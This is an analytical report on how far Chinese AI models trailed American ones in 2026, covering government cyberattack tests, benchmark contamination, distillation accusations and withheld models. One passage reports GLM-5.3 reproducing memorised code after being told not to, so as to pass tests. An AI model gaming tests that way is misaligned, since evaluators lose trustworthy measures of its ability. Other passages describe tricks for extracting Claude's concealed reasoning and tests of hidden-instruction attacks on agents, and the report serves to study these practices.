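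Results on harder mathematics support this explanation. Chinese models get almost perfect scores on school contests, but in Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, K3 scored below an American model seven months older. FrontierScience fits less well, because V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by only five points even though the test is far from saturated (GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of the questions). Saturation also can't explain why K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 by 18 points on OTIS-AIME, where Opus 4 got only two thirds of the questions right.

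#### Long tasks and weak elicitation

Long tasks can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in results. Suppose one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 95%. On a one-step task they are four points apart. If a task has 32 steps and a single failure ends the attempt, the first model finishes about 72% of the time (0.99³²) and the second about 19% (0.95³²). Real models can often retry a failed step, which narrows the gap, though it may widen if later steps are harder.

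This would explain why Chinese models trail most on hacking and on rewriting whole programs, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. It doesn't explain ARC-AGI-2 as well, because those puzzles are hard but don't require a long series of steps that depend on each other. V4 may be weak at unfamiliar problems, or American laboratories may have worked harder on a well-known American test.

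Weak elicitation could also widen the gap on agentic tests, because CAISI used one basic harness for every model. But the same harness produced only a seven-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI describes the harness as applying to the agentic tests, which do not include ARC-AGI-2. A poor setup could still lower V4's PortBench score by several points, for example if V4 needs more tokens than its rivals and gets cut off. The effect would have to be far larger to explain the 34-point gap.

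V4's results most likely reflect a mixture of saturated exams and long tasks that expose less reliable models. Contamination may have added a few points to V4's mathematics scores, which were high even compared with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Testers could measure its effect on programming scores by writing private tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified and checking that they are equally hard. If V4 did much worse on the private tasks than on the public ones and American models did not, that would be strong evidence of contamination or training aimed at the public test.

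### Cyberattack tests by two governments

K3 was tested less than V4 and GLM-5.2, and all of K3's tests were about cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 tasks based on real faults in web browser software. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models, which the two institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any task, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

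The size of the gap depends heavily on which American models K3 is compared with. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, completed two weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. K3 was therefore six to nine points behind two of the best American models of that spring, and 44 points behind the unnamed leaders. The comparison is approximate, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% in the first report to 24% in the second. Even so, most of the 44-point gap seems to come from the newest or most restricted American models.

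The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best two American models did so in six and seven of ten.

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%, and seven in ten with a rate from about 40% to 89%. The average number of steps is more informative because it reflects how far each attempt got. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, which would hurt K3 if it uses more tokens per step than its rivals.

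The two institutes switched off the outer safety filters on the American models but left K3 as it was. This is the right choice for comparing what laboratories can build, because a model may be able to give an answer that a filter blocks. But ordinary customers can't use the unfiltered American versions, so the results overstate the American advantage in the models available to them. K3's safeguards are unlikely to have distorted its results, because they did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

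#### The British study of the lag

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a more precise result for GLM-5.2 and V4. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones requiring ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

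The lag was longer on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The institute also can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long period.

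GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled, so wasting tokens doesn't seem to have been its problem. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for the best prompts and settings for each one.

UK AISI estimates an overall gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, gives a similar range of four to eight months for open-weight models in general. The July study warns against applying its estimate to skills other than cybersecurity. It also says the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April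 2026.

### Tests since August 2026

Several testers have examined GLM-5.3 since Z.ai launched it in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

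Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese competitor Z.ai, produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down a rival's ability, but it was also arguing that Z.ai had released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, and a stronger GLM-5.3 supports that argument.

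In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports the view that Chinese models are improving quickly at cyber tasks, but a comparison between two Chinese models gives little evidence of the gap between Chinese and American ones.

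The gap was wider in longer tests by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The Straits Times cautions that the two sets of scenarios differed. But the difference between Anthropic's results and Irregular's resembles UK AISI's finding that the lag is longer on whole networks than on short tasks.

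Irregular also found direct evidence of memorisation. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to, and reached correct answers that way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, treats this as cheating. A tester who counted only correct answers would have missed the memorisation. Tests based on published code can therefore overstate how well a 2026 Chinese model would do on code it has never seen.

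Z.ai's own figures are similarly uneven. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding software faults, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

#### Tests on which Chinese models did well

Chinese models don't always trail American ones on new tests. In November the Israeli company A Security tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 against five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, on websites it had newly built with deliberate faults. V4.1 Flash found 93% of the faults in every run, more than any other model. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, level with the best American model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and was the only model to find every fault at least once in three runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery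 New Test* points out that no model could have trained on these websites.

The margin is smaller than it looks. Each website had 14 faults, so a model would score 93% for finding 13 of them and 86% for finding 12. The comparison also included no Anthropic models. Most importantly, A Security ran every model inside its own system of four cooperating agents and gave it a list of leads to follow. That system did much of the planning, which may be the hardest part for Chinese models. The result is good evidence that Chinese models can do short, well-defined security work as well as several American models, but weak evidence about longer attacks.

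Some general leaderboards show near-parity too. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench, which regularly renews its questions, at 3% in October, down from about 9% in May. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). If Chinese models scored well mainly because they had already seen old questions, the gap should have been wider on a renewed test. But only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

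The results on Artificial Analysis's index were very different. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third in July to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models. By late November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one. Part of the drop came from new tests in the index, including one that measures how often a model invents facts. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests.

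LiveBench and Artificial Analysis, both outside testers, compared leading models from the same autumn, yet one found near-parity and the other a wide gap, so someone could cite an honest leaderboard for either conclusion. Both found American models ahead, as do most of the other tests described here. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also finds that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind.

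### Objections to government testing

There are reasons to question CAISI's neutrality in judging Chinese AI. Its official duties include representing American interests abroad and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. President Trump's AI plan directs it to assess the capabilities of "adversary" systems. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

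Lutnick's summary was broader than the results supported. CAISI's figures show DeepSeek's V3.1 about a point behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on MMLU-Pro, and ahead of Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. CAISI's wording can also sound harsher than its numbers. CAISI described K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on V3.1, although the model scored nearly 14 points higher on one of the two hacking tests and about seven points higher on each mathematics test.

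CAISI's best defence against a charge of picking favourable tests is that it committed to its suite before it saw V4's results. Readers have to trust CAISI on this, since its report doesn't point to a public record of the commitment. The GLM-5.2 assessment provides a better check. Eight of its nine capability tests had already appeared in the report on V4, more than six weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so CAISI could not have chosen those eight to make that model look weak.

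For the ninth test, CAISI replaced ARC-AGI-2, where V4 had done badly, with ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 did badly. The change doesn't clearly favour either country, but it means the two models' overall results are not strictly comparable.

CAISI has also responded to criticism that its testing was careless by reproducing some of the developers' exam scores. This makes a broken setup unlikely, but it doesn't show that the harness let the models perform at their best on tasks with hundreds of steps. A stronger check would be to rerun PortBench in each developer's preferred harness. CAISI could do this without revealing any questions, because it already runs the Chinese models on its own machines.

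British participation helps because UK AISI has its own tests and no duty to promote American industry. Its separate study matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, and CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with that model. This agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI's cyber results depend on one faulty or slanted test, though it doesn't remove every suspicion of political bias, because Britain is a close American ally. There is no similar British check on PortBench or on CAISI's overall estimates.

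Testers outside government give little reason to think that CAISI exaggerates the gap in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, while CAISI estimates a lag of four months. The two estimates use different tests and methods, but if CAISI were biased against Chinese models, its estimate would more likely be the larger one.

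CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also found GLM-5.2 more resistant than other open-weight models to attacks that hijack an agent with hidden instructions. None of the 31 publicly available attacks in CAISI's set succeeded against GLM-5.2.

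### Evaluators in China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, started an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and announced a new round of evaluations in 2026. The ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) calls CAICT's programme the most regularly updated of the three Chinese safety evaluations it reviewed. CAICT works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part.

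These evaluations mainly concern safety and security, so they neither support nor contradict CAISI's estimates of the capability gap. One planned assessment, of how autonomously AI systems write code, is more relevant. It would be useful for comparing countries only if it included American models and published their scores beside the Chinese ones.

Academic researchers in China have been willing to publish unflattering results about Chinese models, as the Fudan group did with Alibaba's Qwen.

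## Evidence on training with the outputs of American models

Outside tests can show how well a Chinese model performs, but not where it got its skills. American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories got many of these skills by distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models. People draw two conclusions from this accusation, often without separating them.

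New tests can settle whether a distilled model is less capable than its scores suggest. Distillation may also make a model weaker evidence of what its laboratory could build alone, but no test of the model can settle that, because two models with identical weights would give the same answers even if one developer had trained its model on Claude's outputs and the other had never used Claude.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

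The simplest form of distillation trains a model using only a stronger model's answers. A developer sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to assign a higher probability to each token of the teacher's answers. These answers give the student examples of good output, but short ones contain little of the reasoning the teacher used to reach them.

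Training on the teacher's reasoning supplies the missing steps. American companies try to hide those steps, so distillers look for other ways to get them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. This reasoning may differ from what Claude did to reach the answer, but it can still be useful for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

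The teacher model can also grade answers that the student model writes, and training then rewards the answers with the best grades. DeepSeek's R1 learned in a similar way from a program that checked its answers, but a teacher model can also grade essays or designs that no program can check. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers too. An employee of a Chinese company described a newer variation, in which the American model repeatedly reviews the Chinese model's answer, lists its faults and suggests corrections. The account comes from SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean report based on interviews by The Information.

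A student model learns most about the kinds of question its developer sampled. If most of the samples are programming sessions, its training data will contain thousands of repaired bugs and few examples of anything else. The data may also contain few mistakes, because polished answers rarely include them, so the model may learn little about recovering when a plan goes wrong. Such a model could do well on familiar tests and badly on long or unusual tasks. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compares distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests, although she attributes much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

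But a student model can also become better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. If a developer has it try each problem four times and keeps only the solutions that pass a check, the developer will have correct solutions to about 97% of the problems (1 − 0.4⁴), provided the attempts are independent. Training on those solutions could raise the student's success rate above 60%, and practice on its own attempts could raise it further.

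### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign. In September it accused seven Chinese laboratories and reported much higher counts. The September figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek in this table come from two summaries of Anthropic's report, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

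| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused of running a proxy service |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

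This is fairly good evidence that the laboratories used Claude, although only Anthropic can see the full logs. The exact counts are less certain because Chinese laboratories reach Claude through resellers, who mix the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic also found that some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to TechInformed, Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry".

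The logs are much weaker evidence of how far Claude improved any particular Chinese model. MiniMax had by far the highest count in February, yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot made the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier that year. DeepSeek released V4 in April, so the 12 million exchanges in July can't have contributed to it. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, so only some of its 23 million exchanges could have contributed to that model.

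If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would contain 46 billion. Laboratories typically use trillions of tokens for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text, so Claude's outputs could have replaced very little of it. They could have made up a large part of the data for post-training, the later stage that refines how a model handles particular tasks. The 2,000 figure is a guess, and long programming sessions could contain far more tokens, but both conclusions would hold even if the average were much higher.

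Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at the time may have been partly testing Claude. Downloaded weights can't forward a request to another company, so tests run on private machines avoid this problem.

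Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures, because it competes with the companies it accuses and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for American controls on chip exports. Austin Horng-En Wang of RAND, an American research organisation, suggested that Anthropic may have timed the announcement to help make that case. This interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, though inventing millions of exchanges would be risky because OpenAI and Google watch for similar traffic.

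### What governments and other companies add

Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in February that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models using new and better disguised methods. OpenAI later linked an attempt to extract its models' reasoning to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Accusations from two competing companies are stronger evidence than one company's alone, but they are not fully independent because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories.

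On 23 April, the White House also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns, in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The memorandum named no company. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would allow sanctions against the organisations responsible, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The White House also claimed that models made through such campaigns look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but don't match their full performance.

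In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve K3. Anthropic's September report is compatible with this, since one of the distillation cases it describes involved a model from the Fable or Mythos class. Most of the campaigns in the report, however, targeted the older Opus models. No outsider appears to have confirmed that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs.

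On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies may know things that Anthropic can't see, but to support that statement they would need to know what else went into the models. Even extensive evidence of extraction doesn't show how good the models would have been without it.

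#### Similar style

Outsiders can gather some evidence themselves by comparing how models write. They give a Chinese and an American model the same prompts and measure how often the responses share words, formatting and phrases, or they count how often the Chinese model identifies itself as Claude or ChatGPT. A strong resemblance means the Chinese model was probably trained on text from the American one, but its developer could have collected that text from the web, where it is common, without ever querying the American model. A weak resemblance also proves little, because later training can change a model's style, and a model trained only on scores from an American model might never be trained on its prose.

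A deliberate fingerprint would be more convincing evidence. A researcher at a Chinese company told The Information that GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models seem to use natural but statistically less common words, leaving a trace in their answers. In a test with 1,000 places where either a common word or a rarer one would fit, ordinary models that used the rarer word 5% of the time would use it about 50 times, with a standard error of about seven. A model that had learned from fingerprinted answers to use it 10% of the time would use it about 100 times, far more than chance could explain.

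If Anthropic or OpenAI published such a fingerprint after retiring it, anyone could look for it in an open-weight model. A model could also pick up the fingerprint by accident from American models' answers posted online, so it would be stronger evidence of deliberate training if it appeared mostly in the kinds of task that the laboratory had allegedly sampled.

### The denials

China's government rejects the accusations as baseless, and its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture (how the network's parts are arranged), not distillation. Outsiders can partly check this explanation because the published files show K3's architecture. Researchers could train small models with and without Moonshot's changes to see how much they help. This would test whether the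 changes could explain the improvement, but it couldn't rule out that distillation also contributed.

DeepSeek gave a more limited denial during *Nature*'s review of R1. According to Scientific American, it told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from the web and would have taken in any AI-written text already there. This denial concerns OpenAI and a model from January 2025, so it does not address what Anthropic says DeepSeek later did with Claude.

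The accusations of covert access are credible but mostly unverified, because no independent party appears to have examined the request logs or traced American models' outputs into a leading Chinese model's training data. The claims about how much that access helped are even weaker. Outsiders have tested only the claim that distilled models perform worse than their scores suggest.

### Whether distilled models are weaker than they look

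K3's results seem to support that claim, because it did well on general benchmarks but far worse than the leading American models on the government cyberattack tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason for this gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a developer who trained a model on Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill. The American models were also tested with their outer filters off, which revealed abilities that distillers could hardly have sampled.

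The explanation is plausible, but two other results fit it badly. Claude's filters also block many biology questions, yet an unfiltered copy of K3 did well on the biology test in Agarwal's safety audit. K3 could have learned those answers from textbooks, so this is only a partial objection. DeepSeek V4 trailed badly on CAISI's private programming test, even though Anthropic says programming is one of the subjects distillers sampled most. Difficulty with long tasks would explain both V4's programming result and K3's cyber results without involving filters.

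Anthropic also says, citing its own research, that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber and biological abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, gaps in the sampled topics wouldn't explain K3's weakness. Anthropic wants to show that distillation is dangerous, which gives it a reason to emphasise how far the benefits spread, while the White House emphasised in its memorandum how incomplete they are. Both can be partly right, but it is inconsistent to dismiss Chinese models as copies that lack real capability while also relying on those copies being fully capable.

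#### A student that beat its alleged teacher

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), published by the security group Dual Use, gives the most direct counterexample. The group tested GLM-5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, on ten security scenarios based on unpublished faults that the group had found itself. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 overall. Because the answers were secret, neither contamination nor benchmark selection by Z.ai can easily explain the result.

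Ten scenarios is a small sample. If two equally good models took ten tests with no ties, a given one would win at least seven about 17% of the time. The group chose the scenarios, and others can't rerun them without access to the faults. The group also works on using open-weight models for security research, so it benefits from showing that they are good at it. If Opus 4.6 refused some requests, or Anthropic's filters interfered, the comparison would understate what Opus can do.

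Larger tests suggest that GLM-5.1's advantage was narrow. CAISI and UK AISI found that its successor, GLM-5.2, was at best about level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. If GLM-5.1 had been better than Opus 4.6 at hacking in general, GLM-5.2 should have been clearly ahead. Lebovic doesn't claim that GLM-5.1 was better in general, and reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat it.

In Lebovic's tests, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did very badly on the private scenarios despite its high public scores, whereas Qwen 3.6 Plus regularly beat Opus 4.6. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train both generations. If so, knowing that a model was distilled isn't enough to tell whether its high public scores reflect real skill.

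In tests by Fasano and colleagues, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos. Z.ai may have built on what it learned from weaker Claude models, but it can't have copied this skill from Mythos unless Anthropic failed to detect the distillation.

The general claim that distilled models can't match their teachers is therefore probably wrong. Several Chinese models did do worse on new tests than their published scores implied, but those tests measure the shortfall directly, and the accusation of distillation adds little further evidence.

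### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Whether Chinese laboratories depend on American models is harder to judge, because the evidence would have to come from what the laboratories build when they can't use those models. Something close to an experiment began in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI started acting more aggressively against distillation. Chinese developers told The Information that American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model, and that some OpenAI models give worse answers when one account asks too much in an hour. Employees said it had become almost impossible to obtain a leading American model's full reasoning.

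If Chinese laboratories relied heavily on those outputs, their progress should have slowed, and there are signs that it did. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. By late November the best Chinese model was also well behind the best American one on Artificial Analysis's index, though the firm had changed its method.

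One source told The Information that people at DeepSeek expected their gap with the best American models, then three to six months, to grow to nine months if distillation became completely impossible. On that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. DeepSeek would then depend substantially on distillation but could still build a model less than a year behind the frontier without it. Tom's Hardware also gives the nine-month figure but cites The Information, so both reports rest on one anonymous source. The figure is also a forecast about a complete cut-off, which had not happened.

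#### Chips and other causes

The main difficulty is that the United States tightened access to chips at almost the same time. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires some overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A slowdown after that date could come from either restriction.

GLM-5.5 was due the same month the rule began, and existing suppliers had until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, so an immediate loss of rented chips is unlikely to explain the whole delay. But companies can react before a deadline, and Moonshot had already withdrawn from a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's sources. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and larger models often take longer to train even without problems.

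Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would mainly hurt post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on computing would hurt the long pretraining runs behind the flagships. If he is right, a late flagship is weak evidence of dependence on American outputs. The smaller releases are a better test, and they had not stopped. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says that a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. Independent tests are needed to show whether the model improved as much as its predecessors did.

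Old transcripts may also delay the effect. A laboratory that collected millions of exchanges before September can keep training on them for months, though its models will learn from them only what the older American models could do. The first models built mostly without new American outputs might not appear until well into 2027. Faster progress by American companies would widen the gap even if Chinese laboratories kept improving at their old rate. Researchers should therefore compare each Chinese model with its predecessors as well as with frontier models.

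Comparing slowdowns across laboratories and skills would separate the causes better than measuring any single delay. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. If the computing rule is the main cause, those two should slow down most. If distillation matters more, laboratories accused of it should also slow down even if they rent little computing abroad, and the slowdown should be greatest in skills they sampled heavily from Claude, such as agentic programming. Progress in mathematics should slow less, because a program can check many answers and a model can learn from its own attempts.

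By early December 2026 there was too little evidence to make that comparison. One late flagship model, a few anonymous accounts and a wider gap on a revised index make it more likely that Chinese models depend to some extent on American outputs, but they don't show how much. The restrictions were also incomplete, since Chinese companies still had teams working on new ways to distil American models.

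## Evidence on what Chinese laboratories do not release

Distillation could make a released model look better than anything its laboratory could build alone. But a laboratory can also have stronger models than those it releases. It may sell its best model only as an online service, weaken a model before publishing the weights, or use a new one privately for months before launching it.

### Open, closed and late releases

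Chinese companies published the weights of most of their leading models in 2026, sometimes a week or two after launch. ByteDance and Alibaba were the main exceptions.

| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | ByteDance | February | not published |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | April | published |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June | published |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | promised within 11 days of launch |
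| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August | published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October | published 12 days after launch |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November | not published |

The top Chinese model on Arena in March came from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance was still experimenting with the model before settling on a final version when voters started judging it, according to ByteDance Seed's *Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026).

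ByteDance's closed model leads GLM-5, the best open-weight model, by ten points, which means voters should prefer it only about 51% of the time. Alibaba's best entry, at 1,449, was slightly below GLM-5. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open one, counting all countries, grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Most of the March 2026 lead was a gap between America and China, since 39 of the 49 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 separated Opus from ByteDance's model.

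Alibaba did not release the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, though *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (Transpacifica) reports that Alibaba had already kept a top model closed by April. On 4 December Alibaba published the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model with 35 billion parameters, according to *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026). Anyone who judged Alibaba by that model would be testing one about one seventieth the size of the flagship.

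A closed flagship isn't necessarily better than other companies' open ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beat both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding, in a comparison Alibaba ran itself. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) gives the scores on one of those tests, DeepSWE, as 75.7 for Qwen4-Max and 75.5 for K3.1 Pro, a difference far too small to mean anything.

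Independent evidence gives Alibaba less support. In late November the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index was the open K3.1 Pro, and Tom's Hardware adds that users did not seem to have received Qwen4-Max as well. Closed Chinese models therefore led open ones by ten Arena points in March, but apparently had no lead in November on Artificial Analysis's different measure. A strong ByteDance model that few outsiders have tested could change this. Governments also have trouble running their private tests on closed Chinese models, because they would have to send the questions to the developer.

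Companies seem to close models more for commercial reasons than because the models are unusually strong. Transpacifica cites business strategy as the reason Alibaba decided to do so in the spring, and notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their weights afterwards.

### A model with weaker hacking skills by design

Moonshot deliberately limited the cybersecurity skills of K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 24 October. It removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and practice environments, but kept general programming tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as saying it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

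Moonshot measured the effect of the limits on an internal test of finding and exploiting software faults. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the limits scored 90.5%, so the failure rate doubled. The released model still did better than K3. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures. Moonshot also stands to gain from them before its planned share listing, because they make it look both responsible and capable of more than it has released.

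Without the limits, K3.1 Pro would have come first on the same internal test, but the version Moonshot published came second. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% and GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

The released model still has considerable hacking ability. Moonshot reports that it scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The British and American governments measured K3 at 32% on that benchmark in July, though in a different setup. One likely reason for the released model's ability is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so removing data at the later stage could not erase what K3 had already learned. General programming skill probably helps with hacking too.

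Cyber tests of K3.1 Pro will now partly reflect Moonshot's decision to restrict the model. Suppose the released version matches American models from eight months earlier, while the unrestricted version would have matched models from five months earlier. Three months of the apparent lag would then come from the restriction. Nobody can calculate the real figure from the published scores, because there is no known way to convert 9.5 points on a private test into points on ExploitBench or months of lag.

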